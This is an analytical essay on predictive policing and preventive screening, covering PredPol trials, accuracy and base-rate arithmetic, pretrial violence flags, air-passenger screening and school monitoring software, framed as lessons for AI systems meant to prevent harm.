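# Lessons from predictive policing for AI systems tasked with preventing harms in advance

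## What are predictive policing and a preventive mandate?

Predictive policing is the use of statistics about past crime to decide where police should go, or whom they should watch, before the next crime happens. In a 2013 guide for police departments, Walter Perry and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined it to include any mainly quantitative technique that picks out "likely targets for police intervention", whether to prevent crimes or to solve old ones. Solving old crimes this way is ordinary detective work with more data. The preventive use is the controversial one, and it resembles a practice in the courts, where judges use similar calculations to decide whom to hold before trial.

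Most predictive policing is place-based, meaning that it forecasts where and when crime will occur so that police can direct patrols. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of the record of a 2024 workshop, describes an early tool that marked 500-by-500-foot squares on a city map where a particular crime was more likely. Officers received the map with advice to patrol those squares or leave a car there. The method came from seismology. Some property crimes are followed by "aftershocks", or further crimes nearby, either because the same group comes back or because whatever made the first burglary easy is still there.

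Person-based prediction is a forecast that a particular person will commit a crime or be the victim of one. In Los Angeles, a programme called Operation LASER gave people points for such things as gang affiliation or an arrest with a handgun, and officers received pictures and details of the people who scored highest. Officers decided for themselves what to do when they met one of these people. Their responses varied widely, according to the sociologist Sarah Brayne, whose account appears in the National Academies' workshop summary *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024).

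A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. For example, a short form might turn a defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates into a number, which a judge reads before deciding whether to release him, set conditions or keep him in jail. US immigration authorities use similar tools outside the criminal courts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* describes two, the "Hurricane Score" and the "Risk Classification Assessment", that officials use when deciding whether to release a person from detention and on what terms to monitor them electronically. The department does not tell the person or their lawyer what the tool produced.

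According to RAND, predictive policing should work because offenders tend to repeat the crimes that went well for them, near the same place and at about the same hour. The case for watching people instead of places is that a small share of people account for a large share of violent crime. Both are reasonable starting points. The theory behind them suits robbery, burglary and theft between strangers, but it is a rather poor fit for vice and for violence between people who know each other. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who opened the workshop's session on places, knew of no predictive policing aimed at fraud or white-collar crime.

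### From past records to outcomes

Each of these tools is one step in a longer process. A method turns records of past events into a prediction, and a person decides what to do about it. An intervention follows, which may be a patrol, a home visit, a stop or a stay in jail. The outcome is whether the predicted event, such as a burglary, then happens. RAND draws the police version as a loop because the outcome goes back into the records. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

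Errors in predictive policing can start with the records. RAND gives the example of a district where burglary reports cluster between seven and eight in the morning, probably because owners discover overnight burglaries when they arrive at work, rather than because burglars prefer that hour. If so, even a flawless method using those reports would send patrols out several hours late.

Even good records do not guarantee a good prediction, because every method extrapolates from the past. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist and former police officer, told the workshop that violence in some large American cities had changed dramatically over a decade while poverty, education and unemployment there barely changed. A model based on those three variables would have missed the shift, even if they had been measured carefully. A prediction can also be correct but useless. RAND's analysts point out that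 declaring the whole city a risk area would capture every future robbery, but this would not help police decide where to patrol.

The decision step gets the least attention. Some departments give officers a threat score for a person they are about to meet, so they can take extra care. Scott Mourtgos, of the Salt Lake City police and the University of South Carolina, warned that knowing the score can itself escalate an encounter, to the point of unnecessary force. An encounter may therefore go worse with a score than without one, even if the score is accurate.

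Ratcliffe gave an example of a failed intervention from Philadelphia. In the two weeks after a shooting there, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. The pattern was real and looked usable, but the project prevented no repeat shootings, mainly, Ratcliffe said, because the police lacked the resources to respond. A lack of resources is not the only problem with interventions. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, the research agency that paid for much of the early work, said the agency had wanted forecasts to lead police to the causes of a hot spot. In practice, the forecasts too often led to over-policing of the people who lived there.

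Finally, somebody has to measure the outcome. Very few of the practitioners RAND interviewed had evaluated either their predictions or what they did in response. Some outcomes cannot be measured. For example, a defendant in jail cannot miss court, so no one learns whether the score was right about him.

Long before predictive software, sergeants sent extra officers wherever they thought trouble was likely. They went through the same steps in their heads, where nobody could inspect the reasoning. Ratcliffe thinks an algorithm should be compared with what police do now, "not no policing". That seems right, but it also means a tool should get credit only for what it adds to the sergeant's judgment.

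### What "accurate" means

People who argue about these tools often misunderstand each other because "accurate" can mean several things. The example below uses invented figures to show the differences. In it, 1,000 defendants go free before trial, a tool has flagged some as high risk, and everyone later finds out what all 1,000 did.

| | Missed court or arrested again | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
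| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that does what the tool is meant to predict, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 120 of 800, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 120 of 240, or 50%.

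A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool wrongly flags only 15% of harmless defendants, and a defence lawyer could truthfully reply that half the people it flags are harmless. Both are counting the same 120 people, but the vendor divides by the number of harmless defendants and the lawyer divides by the number of people flagged.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the tool gets right, is less informative than either. It is 80% here (120 correct flags plus 680 correct non-flags, out of 1,000 people), but a tool that never flagged anyone would also be 80% accurate.

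Calibration applies to tools that give percentages instead of flags. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do the thing predicted. Calibration is desirable, but it isn't enough to make a tool useful. If 20% of a group of defendants go on to do the thing predicted, a tool that gave all of them a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a judge choose between them.

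Someone also has to choose the score at which the system flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more of the 200 but also flags more of the 800. Statistics can describe this trade-off but cannot determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how much harm a false flag does. A week in jail harms a defendant much more than a passing patrol car harms a homeowner.

### A short history

Police have mapped crime and looked for patterns in it for about a century. In the late 2000s, more data and commercial software became available. RAND credits William Bratton, then chief of police in Los Angeles, with the idea of predictive policing as a model for whole departments. The National Institute of Justice held symposiums on it in Los Angeles in 2009 and in Providence in 2010. Much of the technique came from retail. Walmart had learned from its sales records that customers stock up on strawberry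 Pop-Tarts before a hurricane, and proponents hoped to find similarly unexpected patterns in police records.

The company PredPol began a pilot with the police of Santa Cruz, California, in 2011, according to *Predictive policing*, a page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns for bans on the practice. Interest then grew rapidly. IBM ran a commercial in which an officer reaches a convenience store just ahead of the robber. RAND's guide, though generally favorable to the idea, spent several pages explaining to police chiefs that the software was not a crystal ball and that a small department could manage with a spreadsheet.

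Several cities abandoned predictive policing programs around 2019 and 2020. Los Angeles ended Operation LASER after an inspector general's audit found no strong evidence that it had reduced crime and raised concerns about inconsistent enforcement and weak accountability. Chicago gave up its own list after a similar review. Los Angeles also dropped PredPol, and Santa Cruz and New Orleans banned predictive policing algorithms, though New Orleans has since rolled back its ban.

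The term "predictive policing" lost favor more than the practice did. By the time of the 2024 workshop, people in the field often avoided the term, even for tools that clearly fit it, and Ferguson described prediction as a common part of everyday police systems. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected vendors to build prediction into the case-management software officers already use, so a department might have it without choosing it.

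Since 2025, predictive policing has drawn renewed attention in a different form. The new tools search across linked records of where people drive, whom the police have arrested and, in some cases, how people spend their money. By July 2025, Flock Safety, a large American supplier of cameras that read licence plates, was promoting software that could alert police to drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns, according to *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns “Suspicious”*, in which Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union argues against the practice. Plate readers also have uses that few people object to. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) mentions finding stolen cars and developing investigative leads. Stanley objects to using plate readers to generate new suspects rather than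 to check on existing ones.

Flock's next product, OS Investigate, goes further. The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which found that the system can connect plate scans with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. WIRED's reporters found 19 ready-made prompts that search for patterns, 14 of which don't require a plate, name or description. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the system returns the people or vehicles that match. One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Flock says the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners and may change before any wider release.

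A search for a pattern of behaviour is harder to evaluate than a forecast for a map square. The forecast specified a crime, a place and a period, so anyone with the crime reports could check it afterwards. A pattern such as visiting three shops is not itself a prediction of a particular crime, and until someone specifies which crime it is supposed to indicate, there is no base rate and no way to count false positives.

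Government agencies have moved in the same direction. The US Border Patrol has spent about a decade building a programme that picks out drivers by their routes, as Tau and Burke (2025) revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) reported that Border Patrol units also use financial data. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for police forces to share far more data, and tools being developed with the American company Palantir that would apply AI to the contents of mobile phones. However, Amin's *Revealed* (2026) reported that five forces in the East Midlands are leaving a Palantir data pilot after the regional unit in charge decided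 not to continue it.

### Preventive mandates and their grades

A preventive mandate is a standing task to detect people or events likely to cause harm and to act, or prompt others to act, before the harm occurs. Because the task is ongoing rather than tied to a particular case, a system that scans every passing car, every day, for drivers worth stopping has a preventive mandate, but a detective who looks up one car's movements after a robbery does not. Police forces have always had a general preventive mandate, and the newer question is how much of it to hand to software. There are three grades of preventive mandate, according to how much the system itself does.

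At the lowest grade, the system advises. It produces a map, list or score, and an official who is already handling the matter decides what to do. The patrol maps, LASER's points, pretrial risk scores and OS Investigate's leads all belong to this grade, which has been common for more than a decade.

At the next grade, the system refers people to an authority without any official having asked about them. In the Border Patrol's programme, an algorithm flags a vehicle, and federal agents then decide whether to ask local police to find a reason to pull it over. Flock's advertised alerts come closer to a referral by the software itself. Some AI companies also report users to the police when a conversation suggests that someone is in danger.

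At the highest grade, the system acts by itself. None of the police or court tools described here stops, searches or detains anyone without a human order. Systems that act by themselves are familiar outside policing. Banks' software declines card payments that look fraudulent, and online services lock accounts, often before any employee has reviewed the case. People put up with this largely because a mistake does little harm and a phone call can usually reverse it.

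The grade records who formally takes the last step, which is not always the person with the most influence over it. Human review, in which a person checks a system's flag before anyone acts on it, is useful only if the reviewer knows enough to disagree. A local officer acting on a tip from federal agents may know little more than that someone is interested in the car. Although the algorithm's flag is formally only advice to an agent, it can still lead the officer to stop the driver and search the car.

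## Has forecasting where crime happens reduced crime?

The best-known place-based forecasting tool is PredPol, which its company renamed Geolitica in 2021. In a randomised trial that the company's founders helped to run, patrols guided by the software coincided with 7.4% less crime. Journalists who later checked the software's forecasts for a town in New Jersey found that fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime. Both figures are correct, and they hardly conflict, because the first measures the change in crime under guided patrols and the second measures how often forecasts matched reported crimes. A forecast may beat a simple map of past crime, but officers may not go where it sends them, and crime may not fall if they do.

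### How the aftershock model works

PredPol's model divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and estimates a rate of crime for each square that changes over time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in square n at time t.
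- μₙ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports.
- Σ means a sum over every earlier crime i in that square, and tᵢ is the time when crime i happened.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω is the speed at which this extra risk fades, and e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718.

For example, suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the rate jumps to 0.03. It falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to 0.01 after a month. In this version of the model, a burglary raises the forecast only for its own square.

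Crime reports don't show which burglaries set off others, so the software has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at the three parameters and calculates the probability that each earlier crime set off each later one. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate the parameters, and repeats both steps until the parameters stop changing much. In the trials, it did this every day at 4 a.m. and put the 20 highest-ranked squares on a map for officers. The formula has no term for police patrols, so the model cannot tell whether a square has little crime because it is safe or because it is well patrolled, and patrols sent in response to one forecast can affect later ones.

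### Does the forecast beat a map of past crime?

Mohler and colleagues tested accuracy in Kent, England, for 58 days in early 2013 without sending any patrols, so that police could not affect the result. The software and a police crime analyst each chose 20 squares per shift in two divisions. The researchers also tested accuracy in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where they scored each set of squares only on days when officers were carrying the other set. The table gives the share of target crimes that fell inside the chosen squares. The "Map of past week" column gives the share for the squares with the most crimes in the previous seven days.

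| Division | Software | Analyst | Map of past week | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software clearly performed best, although more than 90% of crime still happened outside its squares. The analysts spent between one and a half and four hours a day on their choices, and did no better, statistically, than the one-week map. Replacing this work with software would at least save a department those hours.

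It is less clear that modeling aftershocks made the software more accurate. In Southwest, 97% of the software's squares appeared again the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The software mostly picked places where crime had been high all year, while the analyst responded to the previous night's burglaries. A plain count of crimes over the past year might therefore have done nearly as well, but the accuracy test used maps of only the past three and seven days. For longer periods, Mohler and colleagues rely on earlier tests with historical data, in which statistical models did beat standard maps. But Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish study in which past crime alone did "a really good job", although extra variables improved the forecasts.

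The New Jersey check was less favorable to the software. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how reporters tested 23,760 predictions that the company had made for the town of Plainfield between February and December 2018. They excluded 129 predictions because an officer had visited the square and might have prevented a crime. They counted a prediction as a success if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that square during the predicted shift, and they enlarged the squares slightly to be generous. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions succeeded. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

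These rates are low partly because the company issued so many predictions. It made 80 a day for a town that never reported more than 22 crimes of any kind in a day. Plainfield reported only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, so even if each had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%.

The share of crimes predicted is a fairer measure, and the software predicted 34 of the 336, or 10%. This rate isn't directly comparable to Maidstone's 9.8%, because Maidstone's squares covered only 0.11% of a large division, while the same number of squares covers much more of a small town like Plainfield. The Markup judged the software slightly better than choosing places at random. However, its reporters did not calculate how many of the crimes a simple map of past crime would have predicted, so their check can't show whether the software improved on such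 a map. Their data also included only reported crimes, and many victims never call the police.

### Do officers follow it?

Plainfield officials told The Markup that they never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. The town had paid $20,500 for the first year. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a police captain, David Guarino, as saying, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." But the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted squares. Guarino could not explain the sergeant's account.

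Officers elsewhere had other reasons to ignore the maps. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. If the software mostly finds places where crime is always high, they were probably right. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, heard from another city that officers were bored by visiting the same places every day. For a trial in Philadelphia, the researchers therefore added some variation to the places the software selected, which made the forecast less accurate but more likely to hold officers' attention.

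Even departments willing to use forecasting struggled to sustain it. In Shreveport, Louisiana, officers worked 1,316 hours of overtime on the city's forecasting programme in July 2012 but only 410 in September, according to RAND's 2014 evaluation. Holidays, illness, injuries and a shortage of good vehicles all contributed to the drop, and nobody told the evaluators that hours fell because the programme had succeeded.

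### Does crime fall when they do?

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for a total of 510 test days. Each day the software and an analyst both drew up maps, and a random draw then decided which one officers would get. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers chose their own tactics and went to the squares marked on the maps when they had time. The design is strong because the same officers worked the same streets with both kinds of map.

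Mohler and colleagues got the 7.4% figure, however, by comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less, not by comparing software days with analyst days. On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol went with about one fewer burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 14%. On analyst days the estimated effect was about half as large, and chance could easily explain it.

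One problem with crediting the software for this result is that only the choice of map was randomized, not how long officers stayed in the squares. Officers have less time to patrol the squares on days full of emergency calls, and those may also be days with more burglaries and thefts. Patrols could therefore appear to prevent more crime than they did.

The gap between the software's estimate and the analyst's could also easily be due to chance, since it is only about 0.8 standard errors. Crime counts were nearly the same on software days and analyst days. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. These counts don't rule out a real advantage of a few percent, but they are not evidence of one.

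Two of the trial's seven authors founded PredPol and five held stock in it, which is a good reason to want an independent replication, though the design and data should be judged on their own merits. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies, labels the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The random assignment justifies the first label, but the patrol-time estimate is not strong enough to support the second. The Los Angeles police stopped using the software in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it had reduced crime.

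Shreveport came closer to directly comparing forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Its police department built a statistical model that predicted which 400-foot squares were likely to have a property crime in the coming month. The model used past property crime, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. Three districts received maps of these squares, while three similar districts ran special patrols around recent clusters of crime, as the department already did. RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups over seven months in 2012, though the forecast districts spent 6–10% less on labour and vehicles.

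The Shreveport results were more encouraging in two forecast districts under the same commander, where property crime fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their control districts during the first four months. Patrol hours then fell sharply, and so did the advantage. But the commander had also picked officers for their skills, excused them from answering routine calls and given them a dedicated sergeant. Any of these could have produced the drop even without a forecast. The forecast maps changed little from month to month, so it is hard to see what these officers could have learned from them that a good map of past crime would not have shown.

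In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) asked instead what police should do with a forecast once they have one. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers only heard about the predicted squares at the start of their shift. A second group also had a marked car assigned to the squares, and a third had an unmarked car. The last group carried on as usual, without forecasts. The researchers ran the trial for three months on property crime in 2015, then for another three on violent crime.

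Property crime dropped only in the districts with marked cars. The estimated drop was 31%, but the 95% interval ran from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. Ratcliffe later told the National Academies workshop that the drop amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. Property crime also looked lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left. We would expect the opposite if burglars had just waited for the cars to go, but chance could also explain the difference. Violent crime was, if anything, higher in the districts with marked cars and in those where officers only heard the forecast. The counts were too small for any of these differences to be strong evidence of benefit or harm.

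Marked cars may well deter thieves, and the Philadelphia result is at least in the expected direction. But it cannot show that the forecast helped, because no group of districts had a marked car patrol squares chosen from an ordinary crime map.

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review by Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues, found 161 studies of place-based prediction, but only six tested a system in the field. Only three of those six checked whether crime had moved elsewhere, which put them in the review's strongest class. The other 155 studies used past data, and nearly all of those that tested a forecasting model on it reported favourable results, perhaps partly because researchers rarely publish models that fail.

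The six field studies are a mixed group that includes Philadelphia and Shreveport, a traffic safety programme in Nashville with no control group, and a project in Cardiff that used hospital records to prevent violence. The review excluded models that use only police crime data, so it left out the Los Angeles trial. It also describes Philadelphia's 31% drop as significant, although Ratcliffe and colleagues say it was not. Lee concluded that the evidence is not yet strong enough to offset the concerns about these systems.

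### The stronger record of ordinary hot-spot patrols

Police can also patrol the same high-crime places for months without a daily forecast. Criminologists call this hot-spot policing, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for forecasting. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which researchers reported notable reductions in crime and disorder for 80% of police interventions at hot spots. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, officers on foot patrolled fixed hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than the control areas. Mohler and colleagues accept this evidence but argue that forecasting should achieve more with the same number of officers.

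The approach works partly because the places with the most crime change little over time. In a Seattle study cited by The Markup, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A daily forecast can improve on a fixed list of high-crime places only to the extent that risk shifts from day to day, and in the trials most of the squares the software picked barely moved.

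However, the two bodies of evidence are not directly comparable. A typical hot-spot trial compares extra police, often many more, with the usual number. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, both groups got directed patrols and only the map differed. Patrolling the forecast squares could still be useful even if such a trial finds no difference between the groups, because both maps may have sent officers to places where they did some good. The trials have not established that the forecast is better than cheaper ways of choosing those places, which is the advantage a police department pays the software company for.

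### Were the tools just badly used?

Defenders of predictive policing say, with some justification, that the weak results mostly reflect poor use. The software can't be blamed for failing to prevent burglaries in Plainfield, because nobody patrolled the squares it picked. In Philadelphia, the researchers made it pick three squares in every district, including districts with hardly any crime. In Shreveport, commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics.

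A related defence is that forecasts should prompt responses other than police patrols. The R Street Institute, an American think tank fairly sympathetic to the tools, favours risk terrain modelling, which looks for features of a place that encourage crime, such as liquor stores and vacant lots. In Newark, New Jersey, this kind of analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the findings to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. R Street reports that evaluations in several cities found less crime after such tailored interventions. These results are promising, but they are evidence for the forecast and the response together, and R Street concedes that it is hard to isolate what an algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map".

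Poor use also can't explain all of these results, because the accuracy check in Plainfield did not depend on what officers did. And if one department after another buys a tool and then can't keep using it, the problem lies with the tool as well as the departments. Ratcliffe and colleagues deliberately counted crimes across whole shifts, including the hours when a car had broken down or its crew was busy with an arrest, because a police chief who adopts the system will face the same interruptions.

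RAND's evaluators proposed a fair test in which two groups patrol with the same tactics and effort, one in places chosen by a forecast and the other in places chosen from an ordinary crime map. The map should cover a full year, since a forecast could too easily outperform a map of the past week. A third group without extra patrols would show whether directed patrol prevented any crime. The cars would need location trackers, which Philadelphia's lacked, so that researchers could see where officers went. If poor use of the forecasts explains the earlier results, crime should fall more in the forecast group than in the map group once officers in both put in the hours. If crime falls equally in both, and more than it does without extra patrols, the benefit comes from the patrols and the software is an unnecessary expense.

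Such a trial would have to be far larger than past ones. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between districts, researchers would need about 140 crimes in the control areas to have an 80% chance of detecting a 31% drop. Philadelphia's control areas had 68 property crimes. To detect a 7.4% drop, researchers would need about 2,800 crimes, and the difference between two good maps is probably smaller than 7.4%. A few hundred small squares in one city are unlikely to have enough crime, so several departments would have to run the same trial together.

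## Why does predicting rare harm produce so many false alarms?

The Plainfield forecasts failed partly because the company predicted far more crimes than the town had. This problem is more severe for systems that try to identify violent people. Very few people commit serious violence in a given year, so even a system that rarely flags a harmless person will flag many more harmless people than violent ones.

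### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million will commit serious violence next year. A system correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. That produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 0.9%.

The same calculation works for any system. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. True alarms make up a share sb of the whole population, and false alarms make up a share f(1 − b). Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

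precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Precision is one half when true and false alarms are equally common, which happens when f = sb/(1 − b). In the example, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 harmless people. The system's rate of 1% is about 111 times that. Catching more of the violent people would barely raise precision, because a system that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 1%.

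The system produces so many false alarms because violent people are rare in the city, not because it is faulty. With the same error rates, its precision would be 96% in a group with a base rate of 20%, like the defendants in the earlier example. A vendor who tested it on equal numbers of violent and harmless people would correctly measure a precision of 99%, but that figure would not predict its precision in the city. Anyone who looks for a few dangerous people among millions has the same problem, including a chatbot company that scans its users' conversations. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody knows what base rate to use in the formula.

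### Violence flags before trial

The Public Safety Assessment is a pretrial risk score that courts in several American states use. Besides its main scores, it has a yes-or-no flag for violence, based on the current charge, the defendant's age, any pending charge and past convictions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, the flag predicts a new violent arrest, which is not quite the same as violence.

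Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, tested the flag on 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in which the defendant was free for some time before the case ended. Of the flagged defendants, 8.7% were charged with a new violent crime during that time, compared with 4.0% of the others. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

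| | New violent charge | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 329 | 3,456 | 3,785 |
| Not flagged | 743 | 17,859 | 18,602 |
| Total | 1,072 | 21,315 | 22,387 |

The flag was informative, since flagged defendants were more than twice as likely as others to face a new violent charge. But for each flagged defendant who faced one, ten did not, and the flag caught only 31% of the defendants who did. That sensitivity and the false positive rate of 16% were both far worse than in the invented example. Precision was higher only because the base rate was 4.8% instead of 0.01%.

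That base rate also depends on a broad definition of violence. More than a third of the new violent charges were misdemeanours, and only 108, about 0.5% of all the cases, were first- or second-degree felonies. If the flag detected those 108 as well as it detects violent charges in general, about 0.9% of the cases it flagged would lead to such a felony charge.

### Air passengers

European governments screen a far larger population. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send them booking records, and software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. The software also looks for patterns that investigators associate with crime. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples, such as a longer and more expensive route than an ordinary traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

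In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers. Staff checked the flags and passed on 0.11% of passengers to the authorities, discarding about four flags in five. They discarded a slightly larger share in 2018, close to the rate noted by the EU's highest court, where five in six matches were false, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*.

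These low percentages can't establish that the screening is well targeted, although the Commission took them as a sign that it is. The invented system also flags only 1% of people, and 99% of those flags are wrong. The Commission's case studies are better evidence, and they include the arrest on landing of a man wanted for kidnapping and attempted murder. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, replied that such a small number of cases has to be weighed against the mass of data processed.

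Germany publishes figures for each stage. The 2025 figures are in the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from members of parliament. Its passenger total counts frequent flyers more than once.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Passengers screened | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 4,615 |
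| Cases passed on after staff review | 100,406 |
| Arrests | 1,556 |

That is one arrest for every 114,000 passengers. Arrests understate the benefit somewhat, because police also carried out more than 5,000 targeted checks and traced people whose whereabouts they were seeking. The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives the comparable figures for 2024 as 1,525 arrests from 153.7 million passengers. Over the following year, the number of passengers rose by 15%, but arrests rose by only 2%.

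Nearly all the German matches were to existing alerts, such as arrest warrants, so they were not predictions. Only the 4,615 pattern matches resemble predictive policing, and the government gave no separate results for them. There was one pattern match for every 38,000 passengers, so even if all of them were false alarms, the false positive rate was below 0.003%, lower than the 0.009% that the invented system needed. Very low false positive rates are therefore possible in practice. But any system can achieve one by flagging almost nobody, and the German figures don't include the offenders whom the patterns missed.

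### Software that reads pupils' writing

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 triggered by homework.

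Gaggle's precision of more than a third is far higher than 0.9%, but Gaggle looks for problems that are much more common than serious violence. Its alerts also cover nudity and self-harm, and an alert counted as an issue if officials thought it deserved attention, whether or not anyone would have come to harm. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if it had detected 60 of them in the same ten months, its precision for imminent threats would have been only about 5%.

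*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times republished by Value the Markets, reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, were the subject of an alert within a year. That is about 10% of the district's enrolment, far more than could plausibly be planning an attack.

Monitoring can also pick up text that nobody sent. A pupil in West Palm Beach told the AP that two others typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Another program, Lightspeed Alert, had already picked it up, and the two were gone within about five minutes. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses a court case about punishing a pupil for an email draft written off campus. People presumably carry out an even smaller share of the threats they delete than of those they send, so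 monitoring drafts lowers the base rate further.

### When is a low precision good enough?

It depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let B be the value of stopping a true case and C the cost of acting on a false alarm, measured in the same units. If the precision is p, acting on a flag gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C. Acting pays when the gain is larger, which is when

p > C / (B + C)

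Suppose stopping one violent crime prevents 1,000 units of harm. If a counsellor telephones everyone the system flags, and an unnecessary call does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is about 0.1%. The invented system's precision of 0.9% is well above that. If police instead detain everyone flagged, and detaining a harmless person does 500 units of harm, the threshold rises to 33%, far above the system's precision.

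B has to allow for the chance that the intervention fails. If the counsellor's call prevents only one violent crime in ten, B drops to 100 units and the threshold rises to about 1%, just above the system's precision. Even a minor intervention may therefore not be worth offering on such a weak signal if it rarely works.

In Bernalillo County, detaining everyone with the violence flag would be justified only if preventing one new violent charge, possibly for a misdemeanour, outweighed the harm of detaining ten or eleven people who would not have faced one. Closer supervision needs much less to justify it, so a precision of 8.7% might well be enough. In 2023, the county revised its guidance to remove wording that suggested detention, because the assessment was meant only to inform release conditions.

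Many people would object to using the formula as a guide to detention, since it allows any harm to a few innocent people if the benefit to others is large enough. It is more useful for ruling interventions out, because a detention policy that fails even this test is hard to justify.

The school cases show how much C can vary for the same kind of alert. Chele Pierce, a high school counsellor in Vancouver, said alerts let her meet pupils she might not have met before. A false alarm that leads to such a meeting may do no harm, or even some good. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her for looking Mexican replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle flagged it. Officers arrested her that morning. Her mother said the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell.

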